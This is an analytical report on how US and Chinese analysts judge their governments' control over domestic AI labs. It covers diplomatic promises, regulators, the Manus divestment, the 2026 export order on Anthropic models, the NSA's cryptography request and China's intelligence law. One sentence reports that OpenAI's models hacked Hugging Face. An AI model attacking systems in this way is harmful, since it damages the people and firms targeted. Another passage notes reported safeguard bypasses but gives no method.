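# How US and Chinese analysts judge each other's control over domestic AI firms

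## Why promises about AI companies depend on judgments of state control

Officials and analysts in the United States and China hold strong views about how much the other country's government controls its artificial intelligence (AI) companies. These views matter to diplomacy because governments make international promises about the most capable AI systems, which companies build. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the talks between the two countries, describes frontier AI as the first technology of such importance to come from private firms and not be developed or incubated by any government.

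A government may promise that AI developers in its country will not do something, such as train or release a certain kind of model. A rival that wants to rely on the promise has to judge whether the government means to keep it and whether the companies would obey. Nuclear arms control depended mostly on the first judgment, since governments own their missiles. Both judgments are hard with AI. If a forbidden model appears, that alone does not show whether the government cheated or failed to stop a company. An observer who already believes that the government controls every lab will conclude that it cheated.

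A 2015 pledge ran into similar trouble. The two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The word "knowingly" also made compliance depend on each government's dealings with hackers outside the government, which foreigners could not easily see.

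### The promises so far

The firmest promises on AI mostly avoid the question of how much control a government has over its AI companies. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both promises concern armed forces, which each government commands.

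Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up an AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aim as stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither government can deliver that unless its companies cooperate. At their September summit, the two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This channel also needs companies' cooperation, because a government can report only the incidents it hears about.

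Washington's intentions are also hard for Chinese officials to read, because there are at least two American positions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" in the same week that Bessent proposed a system for notifying China of national security incidents. In November, the contrast was between the two presidents, as in the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

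Washington relies heavily on AI companies to comply voluntarily. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House document on internal controls and independent audits. Duball presents it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026) welcomed it in much the same terms in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Trump called the document morally binding, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

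AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have security measures it did not disclose. A foreign government cannot see undisclosed measures, so it makes little difference to that government whether they exist.

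### The companies and their models

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models close to the most capable in existence. The main American ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Nvidia, the other signatory of the White House document, mainly designs chips. The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund; the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent; and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence work alongside them. American labs are ahead, and estimates of their lead range from three to 18 months, according to R. David Edelman, a former White House official, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026).

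The two industries also differ in how they distribute models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and modify them. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe, but adds that many "open" developers do not disclose their training data.

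The difference between closed and open-weight models matters a great deal for a promise of restraint. A company can withdraw a closed model or cut off a user, so a government with power over the company can still restrict access after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to keep an open-weight model from certain users has to act before publication.

American labs keep most of their strongest models closed, while Chinese labs publish many of theirs. This split is fairly recent and has always had exceptions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's open-weight model Llama, and that Baidu had a closed strategy before it changed course. The split has nonetheless become political. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and linked them to cyberattacks. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face,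 told the UN Security Council nearly the opposite. OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer of 2026. Roytburg reported that when his staff turned to closed American models for help against the attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they defended themselves with an open Chinese model.

### The agencies

Neither country has a single agency that can both evaluate a frontier model and decide what happens to it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies that understand the models best have little power over them and the powerful bodies lack specialists.

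| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department, for nuclear risks | Research institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Controlling release | No licensing body; Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
| Industrial and science policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission; industry and science ministries |
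| Security | National Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
| Talks with the other side | Treasury; State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI under voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order added classified tests of hacking ability and invited companies to hand over models up to 30 days before release. But the Commerce Department has also used compulsion, barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model under export-control law.

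In China, the CAC has more regular control over releases. It registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large models. Filings of such services rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The CAC's audits concentrate on how models answer politically sensitive questions, so its experience in approving chatbots does not necessarily make it good at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to CAISI, is a network of existing institutions that does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

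The negotiators on both sides are institutionally removed from the AI labs. China's foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI, according to Asia Society. The US Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI. The next section covers the kinds of control and which of them a given promise would need.

### The analysts and how freely they can speak

American judgments come from officials, members of Congress, think tanks such as Brookings and Carnegie, and university researchers. Many of these people have moved between government and research, as Edelman and Kimmel did. They contradict one another in public and criticise their own government with little risk, though officials have less freedom to do so. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of CAISI after four days because of his earlier job at Anthropic, and in June the administration reportedly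 told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time.

The Chinese analysts whom foreigners meet most often work at university institutes, especially the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. State research bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), also publish, as do official media such as the *People's Daily*. Independent technology commentators write online.

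Chinese scholars, writers and company founders work within limits that the authorities set and sometimes move. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor, and suspended her account after she warned that a national digital identity system would expand state control. Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to admit foreign AI tools. Wang thinks company founders keep quiet for similar reasons, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews.

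Criticism within permitted limits can still change policy. When the CAC proposed in April 2023 to make AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published objections, and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final rules issued three months later adopted many of the scholars' suggestions, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

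These conditions probably skew the published record. A Chinese scholar risks little by writing that American labs serve Washington, but it is riskier to write that Beijing has lost control of a Chinese lab or controls it too tightly. Chinese publications are therefore a better guide to Chinese analysts' views of American companies than to their views of Chinese ones.

Translation narrows the selection further, since editors pick texts that will interest foreigners. Some texts are written for foreigners from the start, such as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which the centre published in English. American readers then choose among the available texts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from a US group that campaigns on AI risk, collects statements that suggest China wants to coordinate. Such a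 collection is useful for learning what Xi and others have said in public, but it cannot show how often Chinese officials say less encouraging things in private.

Outsiders do not have access to the Chinese leadership's private view. Asia Society warns that the officials who shape Xi's judgment of AI may rarely meet foreigners. Scholars' writing is still worth reading, partly because the foreign ministry relies on outside experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs a national committee on AI governance. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue* takes the reasonable view that expert opinions are not official policy but help to shape the debate.

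### The two common pictures

Americans commonly see Chinese labs as agents of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party together with the state bodies it directs. In this view, Beijing decides what AI is for, and the companies build it. Even privately owned companies operate only as long as the party allows, and a founder who forgets this can lose the company or disappear from public view. Wang writes that Chinese AI companies do not act independently in the way American ones do. Official language is often harsher. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

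The common Chinese view of American AI labs has two versions. In one, the labs are private capital that no government restrains, and Washington follows investors who want returns and founders who want to win. In the other, Washington uses the labs for military advantage and the language of safety to hold China back. Writing from Tsinghua, Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that terms such as "responsible scaling" have also served as tools of industrial policy, protecting some firms and making export controls sound respectable.

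Many people in both countries reject or qualify these views. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the idea of an AI race oversimplifies the rivalry. Stanford HAI found that a wide range of actors produced China's open-weight models, and that government support was important to the models' success but not its only cause. Americans also disagree about what talks can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for negotiation. The former officials gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll had only 13 respondents, many of them Kimmel's own contacts, so it illustrates the disagreement but can't show how common each view is. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*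 (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, and want Washington to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown.

Chinese specialists also differ, at least over how to deal with Washington. The CICIR essay in the newsletter's survey of expert opinion argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan objects to a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers any sweeping agreement between the two countries unrealistic and would start with technical exchanges on testing. Dong would not wait for political trust and proposes independent, repeatable tests and tamper-evident records of what models do. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of Chinese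 and Western scholars, examines how general safety goals could become specific claims that the other side can check.

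## What it means for a government to control an AI company

When analysts say that a government controls an AI company, they may mean that the government owns the company, has legal authority over it, can stop it, can direct it, or knows what the company is doing. A government can have some of these without the others.

Ownership means holding shares and the votes attached to them. A majority shareholder can usually choose the board, which appoints the chief executive. But the size of a stake is only a rough guide to influence. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can run a company with a small holding, and a state with a 1% stake can have a board seat or a veto if that stake is a "golden share", which carries special rights. A state fund with 20% may have no say in daily decisions.

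Legal authority is a government's right under its own law to give a company orders. Statutes usually limit it to particular subjects, such as exports or foreign investment.

The power to stop is the ability to prevent or halt an activity, with or without a statute. An official may refuse a licence, or phone an executive who wants government contracts and fears an investigation. A government can have more power than its statutes suggest because of such informal pressure, or less because nobody enforces them.

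The power to direct is the ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise do, such as build a model for the military. Directing a company is usually harder than stopping it from doing something. Officials can easily check that a chatbot is offline, but a lab that dislikes an assignment can do it slowly or badly, and its best researchers can resign.

A government's other powers over an AI company all depend on what its officials know, since they cannot forbid an activity they have not heard of. Officials learn about AI models from compulsory filings, tests, informants and the companies themselves.

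Having a power is also different from being willing to use it. A government may leave a power unused for years because using it would cost money or give a rival an advantage.

### What different promises require

The kind of control a government needs depends on what it has promised.

| Promise | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| Companies will not supply a closed model to certain users | Power to stop sales and access; knowledge of who the users are |
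| Companies will not publish the weights of a dangerous model | Power to stop publication; warning before it happens |
| Companies will not train a certain kind of model | Power to halt training; ability to discover training that nobody has declared |
| The government will report serious AI incidents | Knowledge, most of it from the companies |
| Companies will run particular safety tests | Power to direct |

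Ownership might help a government do any of these things, but none of them requires it. Most do not require the power to direct a company's work either, although that is the power a rival fears will be used to make civilian labs work for the army. A government could be able to keep dangerous models off the market but unable to make its best engineers build weapons.

Timing matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on these models, but only at the right chokepoints.

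### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

International law has its own test for when a state is responsible for a private company's actions. The main text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. International courts treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, although it is not a treaty.

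A state is always responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and armies. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility extends this to a body outside the government if the law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity at the time. A private firm that runs a prison is a typical example. An AI lab that trains a model for commercial customers would not normally qualify.

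Article 8 is more relevant to AI labs. It makes a state responsible for private conduct if the people involved were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The last phrase makes responsibility hard to prove, because the accuser has to connect the state to the particular act.

The International Court of Justice had applied a demanding version of this idea in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select their targets. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians. The Court disagreed, because it required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. But it held the United States responsible for its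 own acts, including supporting the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

In the 1999 *Tadić* case, an international criminal tribunal adopted a test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, which is looser than "effective control". The International Court of Justice declined to follow it in its 2007 ruling on the Bosnian genocide and kept the effective control test.

Suppose a state fund owns 30% of a lab, a ministry supplies its chips, and the lab trains a model that the government had promised would not be built. Those facts alone would not make the training an act of the state under Article 8. The accuser would need evidence that officials ordered or directed that training run. Even full state ownership would not be enough, since the Commission's commentary says a state is not responsible for a company's later conduct merely because it set the company up.

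Negotiators can avoid this difficulty by having a government promise to ensure that no company on its territory trains a certain model. The government then breaks its promise if a company trains one, whoever gave the order. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 works roughly this way. It makes states responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which states must authorise and supervise. To keep such a promise, a government needs much more knowledge of what companies are doing and much more power to stop them.

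A purely political promise, such as the 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons, creates no legal responsibility of this kind. A rival can then blame the government on far less evidence than a court would require.

### China's order to unwind the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out using other software. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, and on December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

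China's commerce ministry said on January 8, 2026 that it would assess the acquisition of Manus under several laws, including those on technology exports and data transfers. In March the authorities called two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report summarised by Quartz (2026). At the time, the foreign ministry's spokesperson denied knowing of a travel ban. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission announced that its security review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026).

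China undid Meta’s acquisition of Manus under rules on security reviews of foreign investment, in force since 2021. The rules allow officials to prohibit an investment that affects national security and, if it has already gone ahead, to order the investor to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position. The parties cannot appeal. The law firm O’Melveny’s *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that officials had never before used the rules to undo a completed deal. It also explains that they did not rely on the export and data controls the commerce ministry had mentioned because those laws give officials no power to reverse a change of ownership.

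China's authority over the deal was not obvious, because an American company was buying a Singaporean one. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers reconstructs the argument from the order's wording. Officials referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which let them treat the research in China and the later business in Singapore as a single project. The rules also cover indirect investment that gives a foreigner actual control of a company in a key technology. This reading is plausible, but officials have not published their own explanation.

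The companies obeyed. Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Tencent, the venture capital firms ZhenFund and Sequoia China, and other earlier shareholders reportedly bought Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Manus resumed independent operation on September 1 with its founders in charge.

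Beijing can therefore stop a sale even after it has closed and the company has moved abroad, and it did not need to own Manus to do so. Its formal authority over a Singaporean company's shares was debatable, so its practical leverage probably mattered a good deal. The founders were in China, and Tencent, one of the main shareholders, is Chinese.

The case is much weaker evidence about Beijing's control over AI development. Officials learned of the sale from a public announcement and intervened only after Manus had moved its staff and closed the deal. The order changed who owned Manus but left it free to keep improving its product. The order also could not fully reverse the deal's effects. The lawyer writing for Chambers doubts that companies can completely delete data they have already shared or cleanly separate teams they have merged.

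### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government's clearest use of compulsion against a frontier lab came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week and was offering the more capable Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic complied the same day but said it disagreed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

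The company went further than the order required and switched the models off for everyone. It may have had little choice, since an online service does not usually know its customers' nationalities.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security found no precedent for a letter that covered all foreigners worldwide. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and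 common to other companies' models.

On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed an export licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of technology to a foreigner within the United States. Anthropic began to restore access on July 1.

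This is strong evidence that the US government can stop a company from distributing a closed model. An American agency took two of the world's most capable models off the market within a day, using a statute that Congress had not written for chatbots. The order also affected work inside the lab, because non-citizen staff could not use the models. But it did not require the lab to stop training, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that American employees had to stop working on the models or their successors.

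The episode also shows how quickly willingness can change. The Act was already eight years old, and in May 2025 the same administration had announced that it would rescind AI export rules, saying they would have stifled innovation. In its executive order of early June 2026, it still boasted of cutting bureaucracy. The restriction then lasted only 18 days. Commercial costs are one reason to expect such reversals. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned that limits on American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese competitors abroad.

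Two weeks later, the government put less formal pressure on OpenAI. No licensing law required the company to delay the wider release of its GPT-5.6 models, but on June 26 it confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer them only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. It added that this should not become the long-term default.

Over the summer, these improvised steps became more systematic. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the June executive order, which invited early submission of models, relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework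 voluntary in name only. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still did not know two months later which models the framework covered or who had access to its text.

The framework seems to have real effects. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, Washington can stop releases in practice.

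The US government's legal authority over AI developers is less secure. The Supreme Court has grown sceptical of agencies that claim large new powers without clear permission from Congress, and developers can argue that publishing a model is protected speech. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Washington would therefore find it harder to control a developer willing to sue than one that prefers to cooperate.

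### The NSA's request on cryptography

The most recent case concerns research done before there was a product to block. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the government. According to VandeHei, Google was also progressing faster than it expected, though to a lesser extent, and the administration asked the labs to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

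Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused at the NSA's request. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who said that all three had, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every lab did. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5 that doesn't mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards against new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies may have paused some projects while continuing to test their models, which would make most of these accounts consistent.

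No report identifies a legal instrument, so the case is best read as a request that at least some companies chose to grant. It is hard to separate control from agreement here. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research, and that encryption was something of a special case. A company that already agrees with a request gives little evidence of what would happen if it objected. (Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which a later section covers, is a better test of that.)

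The NSA appears to want firmer powers. Reuters' sources say it is considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The US government's last major attempt to restrict encryption technology, in the 1990s, failed.

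### Why none of this proves control over secret training

In all three cases, officials knew what to forbid because the companies had told them or the public. Manus announced its sale, Anthropic launched Fable 5, and the labs reported their own cryptographic findings. A lab that broke a ban on training would try to keep the training secret.

To halt a secret training run, officials would have to learn that it was happening, find the computers, and distinguish the training from permitted work on the same kind of chips. They would then have to confirm that it had stopped and had not moved elsewhere. The largest runs use many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a government could hardly overlook the data centre. But a company could use the same data centre to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and officials could not tell which from its electricity use alone.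 A company might also rent computers in another country.

Rules on sales and releases give officials little help with models that a lab keeps to itself. The lab needs no approval for a foreign buyer, and it may not need an export licence if it keeps foreign nationals away from the model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. The American framework might reach further, since the NSA examines some models before release. But VandeHei does not say how the agency learns that a model exists, and the published part of the arrangement depends on companies to hand models over.

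Both governments may know more than this. Their intelligence agencies may watch domestic labs closely, and they would have good reasons not to disclose it. There is no public case of either government catching a lab training in secret, which could mean that they can't, that they have never needed to, or that they have done so quietly.

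## The American argument that Chinese AI labs act for the state

On November 20, 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives warned American companies against building products on Chinese open-weight models. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid to remove it. The committees' chairmen say such technology is produced "under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party".

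That phrase could mean that the companies operate in a country where the Party has the last word, or that they are carrying out its instructions. Much of the American argument about Chinese labs depends on which is true. Few of its supporters lay the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state.
2. The Party has members and channels of influence inside companies.
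3. Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation, gives the armed forces a claim on civilian technology.
4. No independent court or press protects a company that refuses.
5. Americans should therefore count a Chinese lab's capabilities as the state's.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

The legal evidence comes mostly from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any intelligence secrets they know. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require "necessary" help when they are working lawfully. Anyone who obstructs the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

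Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, described the law as a move from defence to offence. China's earlier counterespionage law mainly required people to guard against foreign spies, whereas the new one obliged them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. It also left "intelligence" undefined and tied it to Xi's very broad concept of national security, which includes economic, technological and cultural matters. Some American writers go further. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) treats the law as proof that the Party compels ordinary companies to take part in espionage.

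Jeremy Daum, an American specialist who translates Chinese laws, doubts that legislators meant Article 7 to make people collect or hand over information. The law punishes obstruction but attaches no penalty to Article 7, and Tanner too found it unclear whether merely failing to help would count as obstruction. Article 11 describes the agencies' task as gathering information about harmful conduct by foreigners and people working with them, which suggests a defensive purpose. Other articles forbid the agencies to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. Daum still thinks a company would find it very hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

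Analysts interpret the drafting history differently. A draft from May 2017 listed enterprises among the bodies that had to help, while the final text mentions only "organisations". Tanner took this as a concession. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, Carlsson (2025) thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word so that no type of organisation could claim an exemption. Either way, an AI company is almost certainly an organisation. The revised counterespionage law does name enterprises, which must guard against espionage and "maintain national security", according to the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

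The two sides have also argued about whether the duty to assist intelligence work applies to Chinese companies abroad. Huawei gave American regulators a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to show that it did not have to help with spying overseas. The Financial Times reported a Chinese vice-minister as saying that organisations must assist intelligence work but that Beijing asks companies to obey local law when abroad. Carlsson finds nothing in the statute that exempts the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and notes that a parent company can instruct them.

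What the law covers probably limits its use on AI labs more than where it applies. The law covers help with intelligence work, so an agency might use it to demand a lab's customer records or an engineer's help in searching intercepted messages. Using it to decide what model the lab trains next would stretch its meaning, although Xi's broad idea of security leaves officials room to try. Chinese intelligence agencies don't need the law to obtain an open-weight model, because anyone can download it.

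Several critics of Beijing think the statute matters less than American officials suppose. Carlsson argues that the pressure on companies comes from custom and the balance of power, and that the law confirmed an existing practice. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, likewise says the law partly codified existing practice. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found Zhong Lun's opinion unconvincing for a similar reason. In *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, he says that the government can press a company in many ways besides prosecution. If they are right, Americans can learn little from the law itself, since Beijing could have demanded the same help in 2016, before the law passed.

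### Party organisations inside companies

The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide what the branch needs to operate. A branch gives the Party a list of trusted employees and a way to learn what is going on in the organisation. Its members may include senior people. *Lawfare by proxy*, a paper by Sinopsis, a Czech group that studies Chinese influence, points out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary, which weakened the firm's claim to give independent advice about Huawei.

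But a branch's formal powers depend on the type of company. In state-owned companies, the Party committee considers major decisions before management makes them. In private companies, the Party's constitution gives the branch a looser job of promoting Party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law, with no vote on products or budgets. Some branches may still have influence because the founder is a member or managers want good relations with officials, while others may do little beyond holding study sessions.

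To show that a Party branch steers an AI lab, an observer would need to know who runs the branch, whether managers consult it before training or releasing a model, and what happened when the two disagreed. Very little of this information is public for the leading private labs. The existence of a branch is therefore decent evidence that the Party can find out what a lab is doing, but it does little to show that the Party chooses the lab's work.

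### The armed forces' claim on civilian technology

Chinese leaders made military-civil fusion a national priority in 2017. The policy aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so that the PLA can use commercial advances. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) concedes that practical obstacles slow this process, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request from the Party.

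In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies", according to Asia Times. The list now has 188 firms. Alibaba denied working for the military. Being listed does not establish that a company takes orders from the military, because Congress wrote the criteria broadly. For example, the Pentagon can list a firm as a contributor to military-civil fusion because it has research projects with China's industry ministry.

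Better evidence comes from what the PLA buys and uses. Remler cites procurement records (examined in a later section) that show PLA units adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and patents in which Beihang University, a military research partner, used DeepSeek to improve drone swarms. The patents show that Chinese military researchers find DeepSeek's models useful, but because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the researchers could have used the models without the company's help.

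The best objection is that military-civil fusion is a goal. A government that already commanded its technology companies would not need a long campaign to remove the barriers between them and the army. The phrase has also faded from official plans, and China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 does not use it. The omission may mean little, since the plan still calls for "integrated national strategies", and Asia Times suggests that Beijing may have dropped the term partly because it irritated Washington.

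Military work is also common among American labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and American forces have since used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Few Americans would conclude that the Pentagon runs those companies. They would point out that Anthropic could refuse some military uses and fight the government in court, so whether American and Chinese labs are comparable depends on whether a Chinese company could do the same.

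### Whether a company could refuse

A Chinese company probably could not openly resist a government demand. Tanner noted that the intelligence law gives companies no procedure for blocking an improper demand while someone reviews it. They can complain, but perhaps only to the agency that made the demand. China had also recently issued rules that punish lawyers for statements or actions that threaten national security, so a company might struggle to find a lawyer willing to press its case. Censorship also makes a public campaign unlikely.

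This is the strongest part of the American argument. Without it, the duty to assist would be much weaker evidence, because American law also compels companies to help the government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over even data it stores abroad. But the provider can challenge the demand before a judge who does not answer to the police, and newspapers can report the dispute.

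Companies without legal protection can still resist by lobbying, as Baidu did over the draft AI rules of 2023, by moving abroad, as Manus did, or by complying slowly. Quiet resistance rarely leaves a public record, so the lack of open refusals in China is hard to interpret. It could mean that companies always obey, that they bargain in private, or that officials seldom make demands they expect companies to resist.

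### Who thinks the labs are under orders

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Johnson (2025) argues that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He describes a "state-directed project" that mobilises ministries, elite labs and companies. His evidence includes Xi's speeches to the Politburo, national plans from 2017 and 2025, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and two ministries back.

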